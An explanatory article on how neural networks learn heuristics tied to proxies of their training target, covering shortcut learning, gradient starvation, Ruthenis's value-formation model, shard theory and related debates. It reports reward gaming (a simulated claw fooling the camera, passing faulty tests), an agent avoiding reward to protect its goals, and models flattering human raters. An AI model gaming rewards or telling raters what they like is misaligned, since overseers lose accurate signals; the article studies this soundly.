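# How neural networks learn heuristics tied to proxies of their training target

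## Training targets, proxies and why zero loss does not settle what was learned

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cow". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, searches for the rule that connects the two, changing the parameters a little at a time until the outputs match a collection of examples. The resulting rule can get every example right and still differ from the one the designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the image, and could guess fairly well from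 that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Researchers call this failure shortcut learning, spurious correlation or the Clever Hans effect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the last name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face. One hypothesis attributes the failure to the order of events in training. Early on, a network does not represent the property its designers care about. Each update has to improve the output immediately, so the updates build simple rules from features the network can already detect and that tend to accompany that property. By the time the network could detect the property itself, these rules may already produce the right outputs in training.

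### Loss, gradient steps and reward

Write *f*θ(*x*) for the output of a network with parameters θ on input *x*. A loss function ℓ compares that output with the correct answer *y* and returns a number that is small when the two agree. The training loss is the average over all *n* examples:

L(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a short way downhill:

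θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

Each training step depends only on the slopes of the loss at the current parameters, so training does not favor a change that has no effect now but would greatly lower the loss after a thousand further changes. The slopes also shrink as the errors shrink, so a network that already answers every example correctly and confidently receives almost no further correction. "Zero loss" is shorthand for this condition, since the usual classification loss approaches zero as the network grows more confident but never reaches it.

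In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions, and a scoring program or a human judge returns a number called the reward instead of supplying correct answers. The update then makes actions that led to high reward more probable. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a circuit in a robot's network that makes grabbing more likely when trash is near. Training strengthens the circuit if grabbing in that situation earns high reward. Developers of large language models usually combine the two methods, starting with a long phase of predicting text and then using reinforcement learning.

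### Three things people call the target

"The target" can mean the label or reward, the quantity it measures, or what the designers intended. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, retell a case in which all three differed. Researchers trained a simulated claw to grab a ball, with human approval as the reward. The approval measured how the scene looked through a camera. The claw ended up between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be grasping the ball but still received the reward.

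Programming tasks have the same structure. The designers want working software, but the reward may count the tests a program passes, which measures agreement with those particular tests. If some of the tests are wrong, a model that passes those too will earn more reward than one that simply writes good code. From here on, "training target" means what the designers want the network to compute or pursue.

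A network can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on cases where the feedback was correct throughout training, but the network learned to pursue something else that happened to earn the same feedback there. Better scoring would have fixed the claw's behavior, but an agent that never received a wrong score needs a different kind of training situation instead.

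### Proxies and the rules built on them

A proxy is anything that correlates with the target on the training data but may not elsewhere. A heuristic is a simple learned rule that responds to one pattern and pushes the output in one direction, without referring to the target. *Convergence Towards World-Models*, an essay that models an agent acting in a causal network, defines a heuristic as a function that checks some part of the modelled world and recommends an action if that part is in a certain state. The function can be as simple as a lookup table. Ngo and colleagues reserve the more demanding phrase "planning towards internally-represented goals" for a network that consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. A variable is *represented* when the network contains it in a form that an observer can read out and other parts of the network can use.

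Proxies connect to the target in different ways, and this matters once a network acts on the world. Suppose a network controls watering in a greenhouse and its target is plant growth.

- Watering → soil moisture → growth. Moisture is *upstream* of the target, on the path from the network's actions to it.
- Growth → reading on the scale under the pots. The reading is *downstream*.
- Sunlight → growth, and sunlight → output of the solar panel on the roof. Panel output merely *shares a cause* with growth.

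All three predict growth, but only moisture affects it. A network that keeps the soil moist will usually grow plants, though it will fail with a species that rots in wet soil. Putting a brick on the scale or polishing the panel doesn't make anything grow, although the brick does raise the reward if the reward comes from the scale. *Navigating Shortcuts* makes a related point about prediction with a chain A → B → C. One can estimate B from C, or C from A, but the estimate fails once somebody sets the estimated variable by hand.

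Most of the experimental literature concerns proxies that share a cause with the label. Cows often stand on grass, so a classifier can learn to detect grass instead of cows. The standard test set for this kind of proxy contains pictures of land birds and water birds. A bird's characteristics determine both its usual habitat and its correct label, so the background predicts the label without influencing it.

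*Greed Is the Root of This Evil*, the essay this topic grew out of, argues that training attaches heuristics to upstream correlates of the target. A companion piece, *Value Formation*, adds that such heuristics stay fixed on the intermediate step because the agent controls that step reliably, while its influence on anything later is noisy. Results about image backgrounds therefore apply only in part to upstream proxies. They show what happens when two features compete to predict a label, but acting on an upstream proxy also usually works, so training may rarely produce a case that counts against it.

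### A dozen strings and several rules

In the following example, the intended rule is that brackets must nest properly. Reading from the left, closing brackets may never outnumber opening ones, and the totals must be equal at the end. The training set has twelve strings, six correct and six incorrect. Three crude rules each output +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", and the answer is "yes" if the sum is positive.

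| String | Starts with `(` | Ends with `)` | Even length | Sum | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()` `(())` `()()` `((()))` `(()())` `()(())` | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | yes |
| `()(` | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| `(((` | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| `)()` | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| `)))` | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| `)(((` | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| `)))(` | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| New case: `())(()` | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | no |

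Each crude rule is wrong on two of the twelve strings, but no two rules are wrong on the same string, so their sum is right on all twelve. This sum is a small example of a bag of heuristics. The nesting rule is also right on all twelve, as is a lookup table that stores the strings with their answers, so training error can't be used to distinguish the three.

They disagree on the new string. Nesting gives "no", because the third symbol closes a bracket that nothing opened. The vote gives a unanimous "yes". The table has no entry for the string, so it returns a default that no training example constrained.

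A fourth rule also fits the training set: count the two kinds of bracket and answer "yes" if the totals match. This rule gets the new string wrong too. The usual safeguard is to test on fresh examples drawn in the same way. That would quickly expose the table and soon expose the vote, which fails on `())`. But if every fresh string, like the twelve training strings, is either properly nested or has unequal numbers of the two brackets, the counting rule will pass however many are tested.

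Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran this experiment on real networks. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a million bracket strings for which counting and nesting agree. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. They then tested the networks on a thousand strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. The networks fell into clusters. Some rejected nearly all of these strings, as the nesting rule requires, while others accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires. A small third group followed a cruder rule, answering "yes" whenever the first symbol was an opening bracket.

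The third group is odd because the first-symbol rule misjudges half of the incorrect strings in training, so a network that relied on it there could not have scored 99%. Li and colleagues suspect that the network picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. The rule appeared only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks parameters the task does not need. One-layer networks never learned nesting, while networks with two or three layers learned either nesting or counting, depending on the settings and the random seed.

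Interpreting the components of such a network takes some care. Many of the nesting networks represented the relevant variable, with components that marked the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. But when Li and colleagues switched off components of this sort, they found that some had been pushing the network's output away from the nesting rule.

### Why the search decides

Geirhos and colleagues give an example with images. In their training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separate the classes, since the moons are smaller, and nothing in the images indicates that the designers wanted the network to use shape. A plain three-layer network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

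D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare underspecification to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. They retrained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting networks scored alike on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests of particular behaviours.

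D'Amour and colleagues also separate this from a more familiar problem, in which the proxy contains information that the proper evidence lacks. For example, surgeons' ink marks around a suspicious mole record a doctor's judgment, so the most accurate predictor on that data has to use them. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) bases its definition of a spurious feature on such cases, and its experiment shows that the extra accuracy can disappear when the data changes. The model in the experiment predicted how often one search algorithm would beat another on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the problem's numerical scale doesn't affect how often each one wins, but it does change many of the features the model received. After stretching, the model's R² (where 1 is perfect) fell from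 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 both times.

The bracket strings do not fit that definition. Their nesting determines every answer, so a proxy adds no information, but a network can still rely on crude rules. This second situation is more troubling for this subject because a network may keep the proxy even though it could drop it without losing accuracy.

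Low loss also doesn't determine a network's goals. A reader commenting on *Greed Is the Root of This Evil* objected that even a network with a clean model of the world could form many different objectives in terms of that model, all of which would earn high reward. Shah and colleagues describe the general case, in which two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training returns depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some functions over others) and on chance, such as the random starting parameters. Low loss narrows the candidates, and the choice among the rest depends on the search, which moves in small steps that must each bring an immediate improvement.

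### Three claims

The hypothesis about early heuristics makes three claims about that search.

1. Proxies come first. Training builds rules on features that go together with the target before it builds any rule on the target itself.
2. The early rules persist. They remain in force after the network has come to represent the target, because they already get most examples right and leave little error to correct, an effect that researchers call gradient starvation.
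3. The early rules steer behaviour when proxy and target separate. On an input where the two disagree, the output follows the proxy.

Each claim can be false even if the one before it is true. A network might learn the proxy first and discard it later, or it might keep the old rules without them affecting what it does in new situations. Evidence for the first claim is by far the easiest to find, but it does not establish the other two.

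## The argument that heuristics form around proxies before the target is represented

*Value Formation*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis, gives the fullest defence of the claim that proxies come first. It reports no experiments. Ruthenis describes a simplified agent and works out which changes training could make to it at each stage, so the conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about what the agent already contains.

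### An agent in a causal graph

Ruthenis models the agent's environment as a causal graph, a set of variables (nodes) with arrows running from causes to effects. Some nodes are the agent's observations, some are its actions, and some determine its reward, *U*. On every turn, the agent reads its observations and sets its actions, the effects spread along the arrows, and the agent receives *U*. A selection process then changes the agent slightly, keeping only changes that improve performance on the next turn. Ruthenis intends this description to cover gradient descent, biological evolution and the reward circuitry of the human brain, and several of the later disputes depend on the differences between them.

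The agent also has a world-model, a causal graph of its own that it uses to infer what it cannot observe. The world-model contains nodes at several scales, so "spider" can be a node even if the environment consists only of atoms. In symbols, a heuristic is a function

*h*: *M*ₛ → *A*ₛ

from some part of the world-model, *M*ₛ, to some of the actions, *A*ₛ. In the greenhouse example, such a function might read the soil-moisture node and output a setting for the water valve. Training strengthened it because watering dry soil tended to lead to growth, but the agent holds that fact only as a tendency to open the valve. Ruthenis calls this procedural knowledge, and it becomes important once the agent can plan.

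Such a rule controls moisture more reliably than growth, which also depends on pests, light and disease. A small calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Let *a* be the moisture level the rule aims for in a given week, *x* = *a* + *e* the level the soil reaches, and *g* = *x* + *d* the growth that follows, where *e* and *d* are independent noise. Then

corr(*a*, *x*) = σₐ / √(σₐ² + σₑ²)

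corr(*a*, *g*) = σₐ / √(σₐ² + σₑ² + σ_d²)

Each further link adds a term under the root, so the correlation can only fall. If the three variances are 9, 1 and 15, the correlation is 0.95 for moisture and 0.6 for growth. Someone who studied the controller without knowing its history would conclude that it was meant to regulate moisture. Ruthenis makes the same point with chess, where the machinery that picks good moves refers only to the board, regardless of why the agent was trained to win.

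Noise does not explain why training first attached the rule to moisture, though, because over enough episodes a gradient can pick up weak correlations as well as strong ones. To explain that, the argument also needs the premise that the agent had a node for moisture at the time and no node for the target. Ruthenis gives the example of evolution, which selected for the spread of genes. Stone-age humans had no concept of a gene, so a desire to spread genes had nothing in their heads to attach to.

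The phrase "upstream correlate" appears in a later comment under *Value systematization*, a 2023 essay by Richard Ngo. The commenter is almost certainly Ruthenis, because the comment uses the same model and notation and presents the model as the commenter's own earlier sketch. The comment describes each behaviour *B*ᵢ as an upstream correlate of the training objective, but "only a valid correlate in some specific context", outside which the behaviour stops serving the objective. No single *B*ᵢ is an adequate proxy, but the weighted sum of the behaviours is, as with the three crude bracket rules.

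Heuristics can conflict, and combining them in a weighted sum requires a weight for each. *Value Formation* supposes that training builds a shared channel in which every heuristic records how strongly it applies. These strengths need no common scale. If one heuristic's strength runs from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, the first always loses when they compete. Ruthenis expects only this channel and the world-model to have a consistent format. The heuristics can each work in their own way, since no other part of the agent has needed to interpret them.

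### Why training might not aim a planner at the target

Ruthenis assumes that training builds a general-purpose planner when the heuristics earn at least half of the available reward but the environment is too complicated for fixed rules to do much better. The planner takes the world-model and a specification, which lists nodes and the values they should have, and outputs actions that bring those nodes as close to those values as possible. If training supplied the obvious specification, the training target, the old heuristics would no longer matter.

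Sometimes this is impossible because the world-model still has no node for the target. Even when it has one, turning that node into a usable specification may take many parameter updates. The planner contributes nothing until the specification works, so the intermediate updates bring no improvement, and a process that relies on immediate improvement has no gradient to follow. A crude specification that correlates with reward, by contrast, improves performance immediately.

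Ruthenis's main reason is that a planner aimed directly at the target would lack knowledge held in the heuristics. Suppose one heuristic in the greenhouse closes the vents on a certain kind of evening. It formed because those evenings often come before frost, but the world-model has no node for frost. A planner that aims directly at growth and takes over all the controls would leave the vents open, because the heuristic's knowledge is not in the graph it plans with. Performance would drop even though the planner had the right goal, so a greedy process would not replace the heuristics with it.

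This last argument is weak because it treats the change as all or nothing. An update could give the planner a small influence alongside the heuristics and increase that influence wherever planning helped, without discarding anything. Ruthenis's proposal for what happens next has roughly this form, with heuristics using the planner to help with their tasks. The overall argument therefore has to rely more on the difficulty of constructing a specification in many unrewarded steps than on the loss of knowledge.

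Readers also doubted that the knowledge would be so inaccessible. One commenter on *Value Formation* argued that a network benefits from reusing its parts, so an agent that drinks both juice and milk should not need two separate routines for grabbing a cup. The commenter added that a network trained to predict its own future observations would have to predict its own habits, such as stopping to stare at the donuts on the way out of a shop. Ruthenis replied that shared inputs and outputs are not enough, because one could predict what a heuristic will do and still find no part of it that represents its purpose.

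Ruthenis lists several claims that still need proof, including that "heuristic" is a meaningful unit, that heuristics are under no pressure to become intelligible, and that separate bits of knowledge merge into one world-model. Ruthenis also asks for an exact description of the environments that require a planner. Experiments on small networks can test whether simple rules appear first, but nobody in these discussions offers an experiment on the later stages. A language model pretrained on much of the internet may already represent the target when reward training begins.

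### Proxy alignment and shard theory

Parts of the argument predate Ruthenis. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "proxy alignment" for a trained system that searches for ways to meet an objective that is a proxy for the one its designers trained it on. Their analysis starts with a system that already has an objective, while Ruthenis starts at an earlier stage, with rules that contain no objective, and tries to explain where the proxy comes from.

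Shard theory, developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in 2022, also starts from learned heuristics. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts because similar computations led to reward in similar contexts before. An agent might have one shard that favours diamonds and another that favours ice cream, and its behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strong they are. On this view, reward shapes the agent during training, but the agent need not end up wanting reward. Ruthenis accepts shard theory as a description of an agent's early development but expects it to fit less well once the agent can plan.

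### Christiano's doubt and Turner's answer

Paul Christiano, who worked on early methods for training models from human feedback, questioned how much of this follows from the short-sightedness of gradient descent. He agreed that gradient descent does not find the best possible network. But he argued that if one way of choosing actions gets a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to arrive at it, and anyone who expects otherwise needs to identify a specific obstacle. For a system that understands the world well, "choose what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to beat "try to complete the task", because the reward never matches the task exactly.

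Christiano also offered a counterexample from language modelling. If gradient descent could never find a way of thinking that the network did not already use, it should have been unable to turn a network that tracks only statistical associations between words into a model such as GPT-3, which responds to their meaning. Turner conceded that his argument, as originally worded, could make it hard to see how training gets anything out of random initial parameters. He later changed the wording to say that reward "chisels" circuits into a network instead of only reinforcing those already there.

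He answered first that supervised learning, in which every example comes with a correct output, supplies an exact gradient towards that output, while reinforcement learning does not. Second, in a maze where the exit is sometimes on the right, updates that favour "turn right" at the correct moments must build something that tells exits from walls, but they need not build a representation of the computer register that stores the reward, even though that register correlates perfectly with reward.

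The other part concerned exploration. Turner described an agent whose past rewards came from raspberries, each worth 1, and which now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100 at the end. If the agent never enters the maze, no update can reflect the blueberry. A sufficiently reflective agent might even stay out on purpose because it foresees that the blueberry would change what it wants. Another commenter thought this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward, and would go and get it. The commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an existing program that plans with a learned model, would take the blueberry. Turner replied that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew anything about the brain's reward circuitry.

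Christiano's reply to the exploration argument is harder to answer. He argues that avoiding the blueberry protects an agent's preference for completing the task only if reward and task agree almost exactly everywhere the agent goes. When people rate a model's answers, the model can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what the raters will like, and it can discover this without unusual exploration.

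Turner has argued elsewhere that low loss constrains training less than people assume. Developers often stop training early to save computing power. A network that learns to imitate a larger network's outputs can also reach a much lower loss than the same network trained directly on the data, so direct training evidently wasn't finding the lowest loss available to it. This supports the claim that early rules persist, but it doesn't identify which ones do. Christiano's language example is consistent with the proposed order of events, since a model may well have used word associations before it used meaning. But the example undermines the inference that if the target has no node now, training will never aim at it.

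### What a planner could do with the heuristics

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis argues that heuristics are the first to use the planner. A heuristic can write the planner's specification, much as pain can leave a person able to think only about relief. It can bias the planner's search away from certain plans, as when a person avoids thinking about something frightening, or override the action the planner returns, as when a person jumps back from a threat before thinking. The agent gets better at what it was already doing, and a greedy process can find this sort of immediate gain.

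Ruthenis then expects the planner to start studying the heuristics, because they contain knowledge it lacks. It can observe when each one becomes active, or simulate situations and see how each responds. Since a heuristic controls its proxy more reliably than anything downstream of it, the planner will identify the proxy as the heuristic's goal. It may then notice that two of these goals, keeping *x* near one value and *y* near another, together keep a third variable *z* within a narrow range. It concludes that controlling *z* was their purpose and starts to control *z* directly, a process Ruthenis calls value compilation.

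His example is a vain man who grew up rich and learned as a child to like expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he decides that what he values is high status. He still likes the cars and pillows, but he would now swap them for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. His early preferences determined the new goal but no longer control his choices, so he would stop wanting cars if they stopped signalling status.

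On this account, the early heuristics survive only as the evidence from which the agent inferred its goal. In a new situation, the agent follows that goal rather than the old proxies or the training target. The order of inference can also affect the goal. Ruthenis imagines someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, and who decides "I like spiders" before ever meeting one. Someone with the same reactions who had met spiders early on, and found them frightening, would have reached a more guarded conclusion.

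Further training may not close the remaining gap between the compiled goal and the target. Once the two agree in, say, 95% of cases, Ruthenis expects most updates to make the agent better at pursuing the compiled goal instead of correcting it. This is the idea of gradient starvation applied to a goal instead of a rule.

A commenter on the essay asked why starvation would not set in much earlier. Once the network has a planner that its heuristics can use, the heuristics should fit the training situations very well, so little error would remain to drive the network to form explicit goals. The heuristics would then keep controlling behavior, as shard theory suggests. Ruthenis answered with an analogy about training someone to make people happy. If all the training takes place in one society, the person learns only its norms, because following them works. If the training moves between societies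 with different norms, no fixed set of norms works, and the person has to learn how to find out what makes people happy in each place. Varied training rules out the shallow solution, so starvation sets in only once that procedure gives good enough results.

The reply is persuasive when the training data vary in the right way. Many of the bracket networks learned to count brackets instead of tracking how they nest because both rules gave the same answer on every training string. Similarly, adding more societies helps only if the link between the norms and happiness fails in some of them. When the proxy is upstream, the norms help cause happiness, and the link may hold in nearly every society anyone thinks to include.

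Another commenter on *Value Formation* asked why existing goals wouldn't prevent the planner from merging them. Ruthenis answered that most uses of the planner are brief and local, so a plan to escape immediate danger, for example, does nothing to preserve the instinct that prompted it. He granted that some goals might resist being merged, as some people refuse to trade their moral rules for an abstract principle, and that compilation could stop partway.

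### The case for a single goal

Ruthenis took the argument from variety further a few weeks later in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. A "wrapper-mind" is an agent whose abilities all serve one fixed goal. Ruthenis supposes training environments so varied that every proxy diverges from the reward criterion, *R*, in at least one of them. An agent that does well everywhere must then represent *R* and pursue it. Some environments will also provide barely enough resources to succeed, so an agent that spends effort on any other goal will fail, and training will correct it. Over time, these updates should remove the other goals. Ruthenis presents this as the direction in which training pushes an agent, and expects real training to miss *R* or stop short of it, as evolution did with humans.

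The longest reply distinguishes between whether an agent has a single goal and what that goal is, which the essay conflates. An agent devoted to something other than *R* that was clever enough to see what earns reward would score as well as one devoted to *R*, so reward could not be used to distinguish them. The commenter also suspected that the argument was a tautology, since any agent's failure to pursue *R* could be blamed on insufficient variety. An agent that stops exploring also receives few corrections, whatever its goal.

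One of the commenter's thought experiments illustrates how an agent's existing habits limit which behaviors reward can reinforce. In it, a strong chess program receives reward only for marching its king unprotected into the enemy pawns. Because the program has learned to keep its king safe, it never reaches the rewarded position, so the new reward has no effect.

Ruthenis answered in the *Wrapper-Minds* thread that training builds skill only where it serves the reward. A boat-racing agent might like to turn artful circles before it finishes, but be rewarded only for winning. Training would never improve the circles, because artful and clumsy ones get the same reward, and would gradually shrink them, because shorter circles win races sooner. By the same reasoning, the part of the agent that invents new strategies should also come to serve something close to the reward.

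The commenter accepted much of this for agents that learn only from a reward at the end of each episode, but doubted that such agents would ever become sophisticated. Many reinforcement learning systems also update on their own predictions during an episode, and an agent can improve at a subgoal such as "build a fast boat" without referring to the goal of winning. Ruthenis acknowledged that he had not considered such setups when writing the essay. He also said he would have to move towards shard theory if agents can readily learn, within an episode, to get better at things the reward does not measure. Experiments could test this, but neither side cited one that settled it.

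### Systematization and a partial retraction

*Value systematization* describes a process much like value compilation. Ngo defines it as an agent "learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases" of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, in which people who start with ordinary moral intuitions come to care mainly about total welfare and treat their other values as means to it. The pressure to adopt a simpler, broader value competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the pressure to keep the values the agent already has.

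An AI system that values obedience and human morality might systematize them into doing what people would want under ideal conditions, while one that values curiosity and access to more tools might end up valuing power. Ngo also describes the reverse process, value concretization, in which a broad value becomes narrower. If a system has learned to value acquiring resources in general, and further training offers only money, it may come to value only money. As evidence, Ngo offers only a parallel with grokking, the delayed jump from fitting the training examples to solving the task in general. He says that high-level systematization has not yet been seen in AI systems.

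In the comment that supplied the phrase "upstream correlate", Ruthenis, if he wrote it, partly withdrew his model. He had supposed that training would install an overriding drive to find the common purpose behind an agent's values. But he now saw no clear reason why an agent that values X, Y and Z, and finds a simple W that generates all three, would start to care about W instead. It might use W as a shortcut when planning, but it would keep checking that X, Y and Z were still doing well. He still thought his original account plausible, but "highly convoluted", and no longer thought it necessary.

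His simpler explanation is that people think about the world at several levels of abstraction and translate their values between them. Someone who likes Bob and Alice may use "I like people" when thinking about whole societies. An ideal agent would treat this as a convenience and still care about Bob and Alice themselves, but humans lose track of which value was the convenience. The retraction doesn't change the earlier part of the model, in which behaviours form around upstream correlates. It also makes those early values more likely to survive, because an agent with a good memory would have no reason to give them up.

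Ngo replied that the lower-level values do not stay fixed while the agent builds on them. Before Darwin, people had a vague notion that organisms suited their surroundings. The theory of evolution replaced that notion with a clearer one rather than adding a layer on top of it. Two conflicting moral rules are similarly vague until something settles which should take priority, and a capable mind would have reason to repair concepts that don't make sense. Ruthenis countered that someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute can learn what the whole machine does and still want exactly that.

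How often such repairs happen may depend on the domain. Ngo observes that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and he expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than humans. Human brains are far more limited in size and data than artificial networks, so they have more to gain from simplifying.

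## Mathematical models of a proxy competing with the target

Much of the disagreement over *Value Formation* was about how much error remains once simple rules work. In a small enough model, one can calculate this error and track how it affects a rule that has barely begun to form.

Take a task with two possible answers, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a network whose output *f*(*x*) is a single number. A positive output means the first answer and a negative output the second. The *margin* on an example is

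*m* = *y* · *f*(*x*)

The margin *m* is positive when the network's answer is right, and it grows as the network becomes more confident in that answer. The usual loss for binary classification is the logistic loss, ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−*m*)). Its slope with respect to the margin is −sigmoid(−*m*), where sigmoid(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). A gradient step therefore multiplies the gradient of each example's margin by sigmoid(−*m*), the example's correction weight.

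| Margin | −5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction weight | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |

Each example has one correction weight, which applies to every feature in it. Once a proxy has given an example a margin of 5, the target feature in that example also gets a weight of 0.0067, even if the network has barely learned that feature.

### Two inputs that always agree

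Suppose each example consists of a proxy input, 3*y*, and a target input, 0.3*y*. The network multiplies them by weights *w*ₚ and *w*ₜ and adds the results, so the margin is 3*w*ₚ + 0.3*w*ₜ. With very small steps, the weights change at the rates

d*w*ₚ/d*t* = 3 · sigmoid(−*m*)

d*w*ₜ/d*t* = 0.3 · sigmoid(−*m*)

where one unit of time is 1/η steps. If both weights start at zero, the proxy's weight is always ten times the target's. The proxy input is also ten times as large, so the proxy supplies a hundred times as much of the output. When the margin reaches 5, the weights are 1.65 and 0.165, and they contribute 4.95 and 0.05. On a new example where the proxy has the wrong sign, the margin is −4.9 and the network gives the right answer a probability below 1%.

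Longer training doesn't help in practice. Without the proxy, the target input would produce a margin of 1 after about 30 units of time. With the proxy, the target input contributes a margin of 1 only when the total margin reaches 101. This takes about 8 × 10⁴² units because the correction weight shrinks exponentially as the total margin grows.

A different loss function wouldn't help either, because every example pushes the two weights in the same ten-to-one proportion under any loss computed from the output alone. The only remedies are to include examples where the two inputs indicate different answers or to change the relative scale of the inputs.

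In the two-input example, the size of an input represents how prominent a feature is in the raw data. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, measured this prominence in a set of coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the colour matched the answer 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation between images, and the digit class for 17%. This gap is much smaller than the example's hundred to one, so the example exaggerates what happens in such data.

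### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which one feature is more common than another. Every example of a class contains the common feature, and a share *q* of them also contains the rare one. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either is enough to identify the class. Training stops once the network assigns every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that, at that point, an example containing only the rare feature gets a probability of at most

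1 / (1 + e^(−*q* · ln((1−δ)/δ)))

For *q* = 0.1 and a confidence of 99.99% on the common feature, the network's confidence on the rare feature is 72%. For *q* = 0.01, it is 52%. To reach 99% on the rare feature with *q* = 0.1, the network would need a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻²⁰ on the common feature.

The proof compares how fast the two features grow. Examples with both features strengthen both, but the rest strengthen only the common one, which therefore grows at least 1/*q* times as fast as the other. Part of the gap comes from rarity, since a feature in a tenth of the examples takes part in only a tenth of the updates. Starvation widens the gap because those updates shrink as the common feature raises the margin.

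The theorem needs strong assumptions: the network has one hidden layer, a straight boundary can separate the classes, and the starting parameters already make different neurons respond to different classes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard deep network on cat photographs they had darkened and dog photographs they had brightened. It classified every altered test image correctly but only 43.2% of the originals. The network clearly relied on brightness, but its score doesn't show whether some layer also represented ears or whiskers.

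The same researchers compared the logistic loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *m*), whose gradient with respect to the margin *m* has a constant size until *m* reaches 1 and is zero after that. Training is much faster with the hinge loss. In the two-input example, however, training would stop at a margin of 1, with the proxy still contributing a hundred times as much to the margin as the target.

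Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the effect in terms of a feature's strength instead of its frequency. Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i* in the training data, and *z*ⱼ\* the response to feature *j* in the trained network. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

d*z*ⱼ\* / d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0

Strengthening the first feature makes the trained network respond less to the second. In the two-input example, doubling the proxy input to 6*y* reduces the target's weight at a margin of 5 from 0.165 to 0.042.

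Pezeshki and colleagues proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if the features are coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples. Coupling matters because fitting an example with the stronger feature reduces the error signal that would otherwise train the weaker one. The proof covers classification tasks with two classes and a loss that includes weight decay, and it assumes the network is so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters. Under this approximation, called the neural tangent kernel regime, training changes how much the network uses each feature but cannot build new ones. The theory can therefore explain why a network neglects a feature it could already detect, but not how features form.

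In an experiment with a 500-neuron network, a small change in the training data caused starvation. The training points formed two interlocking crescents, and the network drew a curved boundary between them that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, leaving a gap of 0.1 through which a straight line could pass, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary. A penalty on the square of the network's output, which discourages large margins, did restore it.

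Starvation can help when new data share the dominant feature, because ignoring weaker features keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Both groups of researchers suggested that this may partly explain why neural networks generalize well.

### Counterexamples, and two ways to fit them

Now let the proxy be wrong on a share λ of the training examples. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, calculated the speeds at which the two features start to influence the output. If β_c is the strength of the target feature and β_s that of the proxy, the speeds are

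target: β_c / 2

proxy: β_s(1 − 2λ) / 2

The proxy leads whenever β_s(1 − 2λ) > β_c. While it leads, the loss on counterexamples rises above ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a network that gives both classes equal probability, because the network is learning to misclassify them. This derivation also uses the neural tangent kernel regime and assumes that separate sets of parameters handle the two features.

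The two-input example fits this model exactly, with strengths of 9 and 0.09, the squares of the input sizes. In that example, the proxy leads until counterexamples make up 49.5% of the data, so a moderate number of them has almost no effect on which feature the network learns first.

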